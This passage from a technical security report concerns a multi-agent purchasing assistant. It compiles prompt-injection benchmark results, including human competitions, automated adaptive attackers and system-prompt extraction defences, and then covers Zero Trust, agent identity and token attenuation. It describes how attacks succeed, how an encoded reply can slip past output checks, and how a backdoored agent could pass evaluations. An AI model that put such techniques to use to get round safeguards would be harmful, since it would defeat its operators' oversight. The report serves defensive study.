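Many of those defences were additions to a model. A competition in late 2025 tested how well the large developers' models themselves resisted injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

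Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Entrants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers know that much, so the organisers describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. But the rates are averages across all entrants, and a small number of skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. The rates therefore understate the threat from skilled attackers, who should concern a company more than average ones.

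At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance to attack across the 13 models, and it was not statistically significant, so buying a more capable model would not reliably have helped. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

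Attacks can carry over from one model to another, but in the competition this depended on which model they had already beaten. The organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks against every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

### Real injections, before and after revision

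*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws mainly on injections that a working browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, rather than on attacks written by competition entrants for prize money. The researchers disguised the private details on each page but left the injection unchanged. Of the 38,675 hostile pages, 32,187 contain injections collected this way, and the rest come from an earlier benchmark.

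They then gave seven agents 1,024 tasks involving these pages. An automated attacker began with the original injection and, if that failed, revised it, making up to 64 attempts in all. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded. Some attacks were meant only to change the agent's answer, and others to change something in the application, such as a file or a message.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | Revised, to change an answer | Revised, to change the application |
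|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 appeared about equally safe against the original injections, but their safety differed widely once the attacker could revise the injections. The static test alone would have given a company almost no help in deciding which model to buy.

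The last column matters most for a payment agent, because a payment changes something in the world. Claude Sonnet 5 resists these revised attacks much better than it resists those that only change an answer, and much better than the other models do. All seven models have successors, which may resist better.

Chen and colleagues also tested models as classifiers. They paired each hostile page with a copy that lacked the injection, so a detector couldn't score well just by learning which topics or layouts tend to be hostile. GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model overall, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller detector that the researchers trained on their own pairs, wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on the page's format. It cost about $0.18 per thousand pages to run, against $19 or more for the frontier models.

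False alarms matter because hostile documents are rare. Suppose again that the company receives 1,000 invoices a year and five are hostile. If the false alarm rates for web pages also held for invoices, GPT-6 Astra would stop about 995 × 0.143 ≈ 142 good invoices to catch at most five bad ones. BrowseSafe-Guard, at its best rate, would stop about 13 good invoices. Staff could check 13 properly, but with 142 they would probably get used to approving them without checking.

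The small detector may do worse on other pages, though. Its training and test pages came from the same collection. The researchers also found their candidate pages using an existing classifier and a set of keyword patterns, so the benchmark omits any injection that both missed.

Models often followed injections that they could recognise. In one test, 15 models classified pages as attacks or not, and in another they carried out tasks on the pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged the page and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages. Its rate in the table is much lower, at 2.1%, probably because the table counts only attacks that fully reached their goal, whereas here a judge model only had to decide that the agent had followed the injection. The finding is a reason to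 screen text in a separate step and not to rely on telling the working agent to be careful.

### Gemini 4 Argon against an automated attacker

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a harder test of newer models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated purposes. In one, a user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record some health readings. The attacker's goals need not be harmful, because the researchers wanted to test whether a model ignores instructions in tool output, separately from whether it recognises that an action is dangerous.

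The attacking system used Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest of the models tested. The table shows the percentage of scenarios it failed to break.

| Defending model | Resisted for 150 queries | Resisted for all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

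The bottom three are models with downloadable weights, and they fell almost every time.

Gemini 4 Argon's 66% means that the attacker broke about a third (34%) of the scenarios. Google's safety report of October 2026, as cited by Kurakin and colleagues, gives a success rate of under 1% against recent Gemini models for attacks from the human competition. These results are compatible because the competition set is now a static test, which replays unchanged the attacks that people wrote for 2025 models. The 34% comes from an attacker that could revise its attack up to 320 times against the model being tested.

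The experiment gives a pessimistic picture of Google's products for two reasons. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and they used apparently harmless goals, which a model is less likely to refuse. An agent that would record a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send a stranger money. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. Similarly, adding a payee and paying an invoice are both ordinary tasks for the purchasing assistant, but together they could send money to an attacker.

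In a smaller experiment that kept the outside defences on, an attacker using GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries. The scenarios, attacker and budget all differed, so the comparison can't show how much the outside defences contributed.

The strength of the attacking model made a large difference. When the attacker used any of the three Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 queries in all 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% to 77% of scenarios against those weaker attackers, but in only 34% against Gemini 4 Argon. A company that keeps the same model for two years can therefore become easier to attack, because attackers will have upgraded theirs.

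### What developers report

Developers report lower figures, though these depend on who was attacking and what was counted. Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red against successive OpenAI models in scenarios from the human competition. Its success rate fell with each model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. They also tested a class of direct attack that Ye and colleagues had discovered independently and that had worked against a wide range of models. Resistance to it rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

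But GPT-Red also wrote the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, so the tests used new scenarios but a familiar attacker. A different attacker might find other weaknesses, and Kurakin and colleagues did not test any OpenAI models. When Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's strongest attacks, or kinds of task kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's August 2026 update to its safety report showed that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks when they came directly through chat. It failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, which is how a hostile invoice would reach it.

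In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the human competition. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the same report, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk this implies depends on whether the rate counts scenarios or attempts. If 0.41% of scenarios broke within 200 attempts, the model is close to safe against that attacker. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts on one scenario would be 1 − 0.9959^200 ≈ 56%.

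Results for one model can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Someone choosing a model for the purchasing assistant would want a test in which the agent reads documents and calls a payment tool, because a good coding score would be weak evidence of how well it resists injection there.

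### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, p was 4.7%. The formula then gives about 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%, but about 99% for a hundred, well above the measured 63.0%.

The likely reason is that 4.7% is only an average over cases of differing difficulty. Easy cases fall early, and the later attempts go to waste on cases that are hard to break. Suppose that 37% of cases never give way, and that each attempt on the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. Then

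- one attempt: 0.63 × 0.075 ≈ 4.7%
- ten attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) ≈ 34%
- a hundred attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100) ≈ 63%

This matches all three measurements, but it doesn't prove that the cases fall into two distinct groups, because I chose the numbers to fit and other mixtures would fit too. "Never" means only that this attacker would fail with these methods.

The human competition shows the same unevenness. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if people spread them evenly. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, that number would have been about 30, or 1 − 0.995^324 ≈ 80% of scenarios.

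This is less reassuring for any one company, because an average over many scenarios doesn't show how vulnerable a particular system is. The company's single purchasing assistant may be one of the easy cases, in which, under the two-group assumption, an attacker succeeds within ten attempts 54% of the time. Only tests on the company's own system would show whether it is.

An attacker who learns between attempts, by contrast, will do better than the formula predicts. In Kurakin's test, the attacker had broken 13% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios after 150 queries. At a constant rate it would have broken 1 − 0.87^(320/150) ≈ 26% after 320 queries, but it broke 34%. With only 100 scenarios, some of that difference could be chance, but one would expect a difference in this direction from an attacker that revises its attempts.

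So testers can't safely extrapolate from a short test to a long one. Differences between cases make the formula too pessimistic, learning makes it too optimistic, and testers can't tell from the first ten attempts alone which effect will be larger.

### What hardening is worth

The best argument for these defences is that they don't have to be perfect to be useful. A model that resists 150 queries takes more effort to attack than one that fails on the first, and many attackers will give up or choose another target. The evidence mostly supports this. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 4 Argon were far harder to break than the other models in the same tests, and the injections found on real websites rarely worked on any of the seven browser agents.

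Making an attack take more queries protects a company less when the attacker stands to gain more. The tests above count queries, which may cost an automated attacker little compared with an invoice for 4,200 pounds. The attacker also needs feedback to improve. Someone who can only email invoices gets little feedback, and a company can reduce it further by holding all mail from a sender after the first suspicious document. This does not stop an attacker from rehearsing on a private copy of a similar agent.

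A 2026 test compared this kind of defence with a check in ordinary code. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in the instructions of a Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot and let an automated attacker try to extract them, ten attempts per round. They ran each defence until the attacker had extracted essentially everything, or for 500 rounds:

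| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening the input with patterns and a classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels written into the instructions | 247 |
| Security rules repeated at the start and end | 277 |
| Code that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions | Did not break |

None of these defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made them all look fairly strong. When they did break, they broke suddenly, after a long run of attempts that had produced almost nothing. The difference between 39 rounds and 277 supports the argument about attacker effort, since it means about seven times as many attempts. Combining all the defences except the output check worked better still. Of 5,000 attempts, 23 leaked something, and the worst leak was minor.

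The output check leaked nothing in three further runs of 5,000 attempts each. It works because code compares the reply with a known list of strings, so arguments that persuade the model do not affect the comparison.

However, I think the perfect score means less than it appears to. The check blocks replies that contain text from the instructions, and the researchers counted leaks by searching replies for the same kind of text. A reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter would have passed the check and not been counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoding can evade both. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this sort of testing, and the paper recommends its product. The experiment also tested only whether a user could extract secrets through chat, not whether a hidden instruction could make an agent take a harmful action.

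The purchasing assistant's list of approved payees doesn't have this weakness. A secret can be written in many ways, but the bank needs the actual account number, so code can refuse any number that isn't on the list. Systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent apply checks outside the model to a much wider range of actions. Even with such a check, a hardened model is still useful for keeping the number of bad payment requests low enough for staff to investigate each one.

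## Zero Trust as a security principle

A list of approved payees protects the company because code outside the model enforces it. Zero Trust applies that kind of check to every request inside an organisation. Engineers developed the approach for employees, laptops and ordinary software, and only some of it transfers easily to agents.

### From firewalls to BeyondCorp

During the 1990s, companies came to rely on a perimeter, a guarded boundary between their own network and the internet, usually protected by a firewall that blocked unwanted traffic. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes how senior security staff at large corporations founded the Jericho Forum in 2003 to campaign for a different model. Working patterns had become more fluid and companies' systems more closely connected to outside systems, so the boundary was getting hard to locate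 and even harder to guard. Spencer and Pizio add that the perimeter's defenders were less naive than they were later made out to be. By October 2013, the Forum considered its mission accomplished (Dobson and Hietala, 2013).

The name "Zero Trust" came from Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) criticized an old saying that a network should be like an M&M, hard outside and soft inside. One of his examples is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had access to the bureaus' passwords, and criminals offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up for them kept downloading reports until 2002. The US government put the theft at about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million.

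Kindervag proposed securing access to every resource regardless of where a request comes from, strictly enforcing least privilege, and inspecting and logging all traffic.

Google then built a system of this kind for its own staff. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, explain that an attacker who breaches a perimeter has fairly easy access to everything on the privileged network behind it. Google therefore began removing the need for such a network and moved its internal applications onto the internet. A later *BeyondCorp* paper by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues describes access rules that depend on the device, its condition and its user, with no extra access for employees in a Google office.

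### The seven tenets

The standard reference is NIST's Special Publication 800-207. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define Zero Trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. They list seven tenets, which they present as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach:

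1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, whatever network it crosses.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs.
4. It decides by a policy that considers the current state of the requester, including its software and device, and sometimes its behaviour.
5. It monitors the integrity and security of all the equipment and software involved.
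6. It authenticates and authorises strictly before allowing access, and keeps re-evaluating while the access lasts.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses this to improve its security.

The definition of Zero Trust refers to decisions about each request, but the tenet on access refers to sessions. Rose and colleagues allow that the evaluation may have happened only "sometime recently". This looser standard hardly matters for someone reading documents, but a payment agent could make a hundred transfers in one session, so the company using it would want a decision on each transfer.

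### One request through the decision and enforcement points

Suppose the clerk, working from home, wants to open the accounting database. In one common arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, the request goes through these steps:

1. A small program on the clerk's laptop intercepts the request and sends it to a component called the policy administrator.
2. The administrator passes it to the policy engine, which decides whether to allow it and logs the decision.
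3. If the answer is yes, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database.
4. The gateway lets the clerk's traffic through. The connection closes when the work is finished, or earlier if the administrator orders it, for instance after a security alert.

The engine and the administrator form the policy decision point, and the laptop program and the gateway form the policy enforcement point. These components exchange instructions on a control plane, a set of connections separate from those that carry the clerk's data, so that ordinary machines on the network can't reach the decision process directly.

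NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) lists what the engine may consider, including the requester's identity and role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, and whether the behaviour is consistent with past behaviour. Some engines require every condition to hold, while others compare a weighted score with a threshold.

An engine may also evaluate each request alone or take recent history into account. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. Only an engine that keeps history could raise an alert if the number suddenly passed 100. An intruder who knew the threshold could still open 70 records a day on top of the officer's 30 without triggering the alert, and would have 1,400 after twenty working days.

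The location of the enforcement point also matters. At an airport, passengers pass through one checkpoint, and staff then treat everyone at the gates as safe. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone and advise making it as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the resource. In the purchasing assistant, a checkpoint in front of the payment agent would leave that agent and the bank connection in the same zone, so the company needs a second checkpoint between the payment agent and the bank.

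### Services that call other services

Special Publication 800-207A covers applications made of many small services that call one another, which is closer to how the purchasing assistant works. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, argue that a network address is a poor form of identity for a service, because services keep moving between machines. They recommend five checks while the application runs:

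- the two services encrypt their connection
- each proves its identity with a short-lived credential
- policy allows this service to call that one
- a credential for the end user travels with the request, and each service verifies it
- policy allows that user to act on the resource

A proxy beside each service intercepts its traffic and acts as the enforcement point. Callers must not be able to bypass the proxy, engineers must be able to verify that it works, and it must be independent of the application's code. Its rules can be quite specific, and one example rule lets a service read from a single public path on another service and do nothing else there.

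To save time, Chandramouli and Butcher let services authenticate only when they open a connection, not for every request, though connections may last as little as 15 to 30 minutes. They also leave rules about message content outside the document's scope. This is a serious gap for the purchasing assistant, because the most important rules concern the payee and the amount, which are both part of the content.

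### Perimeters, least privilege and products

A perimeter checks a request once, at the boundary. If the company relied on a firewall alone, an attacker who controlled the reading agent could try the bank server directly. Under Zero Trust, the bank server's gateway would refuse the request because no policy lets the reading agent make payments. The attacker would have to attack through the summary that the reading agent sends to the coordinating agent. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to use a mixture of perimeter security and Zero Trust, and Chandramouli and Butcher keep firewall rules partly because regulations require them.

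Least privilege determines how much access a requester has, and Zero Trust adds a decision at each request about whether to allow that access. Cummings arguably needed the credit bureaus' passwords while he was on the help desk, so least privilege alone might have let him have them. Checking who was asking, and from which machine, could have cut off his partners' laptop when he left.

Buying a product sold as "zero trust" does not give a company the whole design. Rose and colleagues surveyed the market in 2020 and found no vendor with a complete solution. In Dark Reading's *Forrester Pushes 'Zero Trust' Model For Security*, Kindervag describes zero trust as less about products than about a new model of trust. A company could install an excellent identity service and gateway and still let the payment agent pay anyone, because nobody had written a rule about payees.

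### The message to the payment agent

Suppose the coordinating agent tells the payment agent to pay 4,200 pounds against an invoice. Four of the tenets apply to that message much as they would to one between ordinary services.

**Everything is a resource.** The bank connection and the supplier records are resources, and so are the agents' saved notes, which are easier to overlook. A policy should cover who may write to those notes.

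**All communication is secured.** The two agents encrypt and authenticate their connection even if they run in the same building. This stops an intruder from changing the amount in transit, but it does not protect against an amount that was already false when the coordinating agent sent it.

**Checks are strict and repeated.** In one respect, this is easier with agents than with people, because software can present a new credential for every payment without tiring. Rose and colleagues cite research on security fatigue, in which constant security demands wear people down. They also warn that a software agent may face weaker checks than a person, such as a single secret key where an employee would need a second proof of identity.

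**The organisation collects information.** The log needs to include what each agent had read as well as what it did.

The other three tenets are harder to apply.

**Least privilege for each session** requires predicting what the agent will need. This is hardest for the coordinating agent, which may need to query a supplier one day and look up a contract the next. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest recording the requests that services make today and writing rules that allow them. This works reasonably well when fixed code determines the requests, but an agent may do the same job with different requests tomorrow, so a strict list will block some useful work. If someone hijacked the agent during the recording period, the list could also permit the attack.

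**Policy based on the requester's current state** works for a laptop because the policy engine can check its software version and missing updates. For an agent, the most important part of that state is what it has just read. Reading a hostile invoice doesn't change the agent's identity, software or location, so the engine can't detect the difference unless something labels data by its source. Past behaviour is also a weaker guide for agents, because the steps they take vary even when nobody is attacking them.

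**Monitoring integrity** has a similar limitation. It could reveal that an intruder had replaced the model or altered the program around it. A prompt injection changes neither, so a hijacked agent would still pass the integrity check.

Access decisions also depend on whom the payment agent is acting for. If it serves fifty clerks under one identity, a gateway that receives only that identity can't apply different limits to different clerks. The checks in 800-207A address this by sending the user's credential with the request, but they rely on a user's action triggering every request. When an agent finds an invoice in a mailbox overnight, there may be no clerk who started the job. Even when a clerk started it, the credential doesn't show that the clerk chose the account number. Passing a user's authority safely from agent to agent requires additional mechanisms.

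### From checking access to preventing misuse

The argument for using Zero Trust with agents runs as follows:

1. An attacker may hijack any agent.
2. Neither an agent's location nor its past conduct shows that it is still under the company's control, so neither should earn it standing access.
3. Something that the agent can't influence must therefore check each action.

Strong evidence supports the first premise. Adaptive attacks have sometimes broken even the most resistant models, and a backdoor may be present before the company installs anything.

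The second premise is clearly right about location but needs a qualification about past conduct. A record of a thousand honest payments is little evidence that an agent has no backdoor, or that it will handle its first hostile invoice safely. But unusual conduct is evidence that something is wrong. A company can reasonably use an agent's record to remove access, but should be much more reluctant to use it to skip a check.

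The third premise requires more than a separate control plane. Separation keeps the agent away from the decision process, but the agent still writes the request that the engine judges. If the policy requires a field marked "approved" and the coordinating agent fills in that field, the agent controls the outcome without touching the engine. The decision point has to get its facts from sources other than the agent's request, for example by taking the approval directly from the clerk's screen and the account number from records that no agent can edit. Rose and colleagues also warn that organisations may use AI agents to administer the policy system itself. An attacker could trick such an agent into granting more access.

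If all three premises hold and the company builds the system properly, no agent gets access that the policy forbids, but an agent can still misuse access that the policy allows.

One of Kindervag's own cases shows the limits of identity checks. Cynthia Whitehead's job gave her access to her company's payroll system. She reactivated more than a dozen former employees, recorded them as working for clients, and collected their wages, taking about $300,000 over three years. She would have passed an identity check before every entry. To deal with such insiders, Kindervag recommends inspecting and logging what they do. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach, though an engine that tracks behaviour is more likely to detect the attack.

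Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, make the same point about shared research supercomputers, where a hijacked agent passes both authentication and authorisation. Their system, AEGIS, adds per-task limits on the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and on how much data it may move. Monitoring software outside the agent checks its actions against those limits and can suspend or end the job.

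In the researchers' tests, the limits alone detected 75% of attacks. Adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100% for attacks that produce recognisable patterns. The 75% figure is more informative because a new attack may not match a known pattern. AEGIS also gathers evidence at intervals, which were one second in the main measurements. That may be quick enough to interrupt a long theft of data, but a single bank transfer could finish within the interval, so payments need a check before they go through.

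Access rules can prevent the purchasing assistant from misusing its access where the company can define the misuse by facts that code can verify. For example, a rule can restrict payments to a list of approved payees. But no access rule will stop a payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived unless the policy engine also has a reliable record of deliveries.

### Advice from six agencies

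Government security agencies have already begun recommending these ideas for agents. The main example is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it together, and NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand agency, published it on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations to align their controls for agents with existing frameworks, including Zero Trust, and among much else to:

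- give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and refuse any agent that isn't in a trusted registry
- have a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request
- require fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call
- require human approval for high-impact actions, with the system's designers or operators deciding when it applies
- score agents' trustworthiness, and lower the score after abnormal behaviour
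- use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

Taken literally, the last item rules out an agent that moves 4,200 pounds. The recommendation on human approval seems to allow such an agent, and the agencies don't fully reconcile the two.

One of their scenarios is close to the purchasing assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. Other agents trust the results, and the logs look normal. A decision point that checked each request would help if its policy restricted payees and amounts. If the policy let the procurement agent approve payments without such limits, the decision point would let the attacker's payments through.

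Two of the agencies' other recommendations fit poorly with the argument for Zero Trust. The first is to give agents more access in stages as evaluations go well. This is sensible protection against accidents, but an agent with a backdoor could pass every evaluation. The second is to have another agent validate new tasks against policy. An attacker can fool that agent too, so it is worth having only as an extra layer of defence.

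The guidance cites security frameworks and other official advice but reports no experiments or real incidents, and its scenarios are hypothetical. The agencies may know of cases they can't publish. They acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are so immature that reliably validating their security is "nearly impossible". A company gets a long list of plausible measures with no indication of how much each one reduces its losses.

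### Evidence from ordinary networks

Zero Trust has been applied to employees and laptops for longer than to AI agents, but the evidence there is also limited. In 2020, Rose and colleagues judged that the available products were not mature enough for widespread adoption. They wrote that researchers still needed to develop ways to measure Zero Trust's success against older strategies, and that there were too few large deployments to study how users behave.

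Google's BeyondCorp is good evidence that Zero Trust is practical for a very large company. By 2020, Google reported that most of its staff used BeyondCorp every day. But widespread use does not show how many break-ins the change prevented. Estimating that would require a comparison with Google's own earlier record or with similar companies that kept their perimeters.

The company can test some of the benefit without waiting for such a study. For example, its engineers can take control of the reading agent, as an attacker would, and check whether they can reach the bank from it.

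## Agent identity and delegated authority

When the payment agent sends the bank server a request to move 4,200 pounds, the server has to check which program sent the request and on whose behalf. A certificate can show that the caller is the company's payment agent, and a token can show that a particular clerk authorised the payment. Engineers have long used both with ordinary software, but certificates and tokens are harder to use with agents because one request may pass through several agents and an attacker may control the model that determines how a credential is used.

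### Which program is asking

Many agents identify themselves with something like a password. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents that log in with a fixed name and secret, and tools that sometimes rely on shared keys with broad access. Anyone who copies an agent's secret can pose as that agent until someone changes the secret.

Workload identity replaces a fixed secret with a credential tied to a running program. The best-known standard for it is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which the SPIRE software implements. SPIRE checks evidence about which program is running, then issues a certificate that links the program's name to a public key. The program keeps the matching private key. SPIRE automatically replaces these certificates after a short time, which limits how long an attacker can use a compromised identity (Budzyn,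 Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026, *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*).

Two agents can use such certificates for mutual TLS. TLS encrypts connections to secure websites and normally proves only the website's identity. In mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key before either reads any message. The bank server can then refuse a connection from the reading agent without reading its request.

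Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe their company's platform, which gives each running copy of an agent its own certificate when it starts. The platform deletes that identity when the copy stops, by default after five idle minutes. Passwords and keys go only to the component that needs them, usually the one running a tool server, and never to the component that drives the model, so a hijacked agent can't leak a password it has never held. The paper includes no security tests.

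There is no settled answer on what an agent's identity should consist of. Booth and colleagues ask whether it should be fixed or change with each task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. A fixed identity makes an agent's record easier to follow over months, while a separate identity for each run lets staff cut off one misbehaving copy without stopping the others. Their concept paper, which was open for public comment until 2 April 2026, considers standards including SPIFFE, OAuth and MCP. It contains questions and a plan for a practical guide, but no recommended design for companies to use yet.

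### For whom it is asking

The payment agent's certificate is the same whichever clerk started the job, so it doesn't identify the clerk. The coordinating agent could forward the clerk's own token, but then every agent in the chain could do whatever the clerk can do, and the logs would not show which agent took each action. If the agents used their own accounts instead, the logs would show which agent acted but not which clerk started the job.

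OAuth token exchange is a standard way round both problems. In Red Hat's account, it works like this:

1. An agent sends the token it received to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. It asks for a new token for one named service, with fewer permissions and a shorter life.
3. The authorization server checks the old token and issues the new one, which names the clerk as the person whose authority it carries and the agent as the one using it.

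The bank server can then log both names. But the exchange has to start from somebody's token, so a job that no clerk started needs a standing grant from a named manager.

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A company can instead bind a token to its holder's private key. The service then accepts the token only from a caller that proves it has that key, either through mutual TLS or by signing each request.

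### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that authority passed from one agent to the next can be narrowed but never widened. If authority(n) is the set of actions that the nth holder in a chain may take, then

authority(n+1) ⊆ authority(n)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The last agent in a chain can therefore never do more than the clerk allowed, however many agents come between them.

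Some tokens enforce this with arithmetic. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, and each restriction changes its signature:

signature(n+1) = HMAC(signature(n), new restriction)

HMAC mixes a key with a message to produce a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. To remove a restriction, a holder would need the earlier signature, which the new token doesn't contain. Alternatively, every handover can go through a central service that won't issue a token with wider permissions than the one it receives.

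Under attenuation, an agent can delegate only authority that it holds itself. The purchasing assistant's coordinating agent must therefore hold permission to pay to be able to delegate it to the payment agent, even though only the payment agent was supposed to have access to the bank. The company can have the bank server accept a payment token only over a connection that presents the payment agent's certificate. The coordinating agent could then pass the permission on but couldn't use it.

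The chain might then look like this, with lifetimes chosen for illustration:

| Holder | What its token allows | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Have this invoice read, look up this supplier's record, ask the supplier's agent about this order, and have this supplier paid once, up to 4,200 pounds | 1 hour |
| Reading agent | Read this invoice | 5 minutes |
| Payment agent | Pay this supplier once, up to 4,200 pounds, into the account in the company's records | 5 minutes |

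### A stolen token and a hijacked reading agent

Suppose a thief copies the payment agent's token from a log file. If the token is bound to its holder, the bank server rejects it, because the thief doesn't have the payment agent's private key. A thief who has taken over the payment agent's machine can use the key on that machine, so binding gives no protection against this attack.

If the bank server accepted bearer tokens and ignored certificates, the thief could use the token for up to five minutes. But the token only authorises payment to one supplier's recorded account, so an outsider could only use it to pay the company's bill early. A general token for the company's account would let the thief empty the account.

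The supplier could profit from stealing the token, because the money would go to its own account. The token authorises only one payment, but a signature can't enforce that limit, so the bank server has to record which tokens it has already honoured. Otherwise, a supplier submitting one £4,200 payment a second for five minutes could collect 300 × £4,200 = £1,260,000, unless a separate cap stopped it.

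A hijacked reading agent has a token that lets it read one invoice, which the attacker probably wrote. It has no payment token, and the bank server won't accept its certificate. But it can still put false information in its summary. If the coordinating agent's grant lets it pay any account, and it requests the payment token after reading the summary, the attacker's account number will end up in a valid and properly narrowed token. The grant therefore needs to fix the supplier and the maximum amount before any agent opens the invoice.

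Even then, the reading agent could give the wrong invoice number, and the company's books would show the wrong bill as paid. It could also report that an order number is missing, which would make the coordinating agent contact the supplier's agent and give the attacker another way in.

### What MCP requires

Authorization is optional in MCP. For servers that clients reach over the web, Model Context Protocol sets out the following procedure in its July 2026 version:

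1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, tells the client where to find its authorization details, and should list the permissions that the call needs.
2. The client sends the user to the authorization server, naming the MCP server it wants to use.
3. The user approves, and the authorization server issues a token for that MCP server.
4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token was meant for it.

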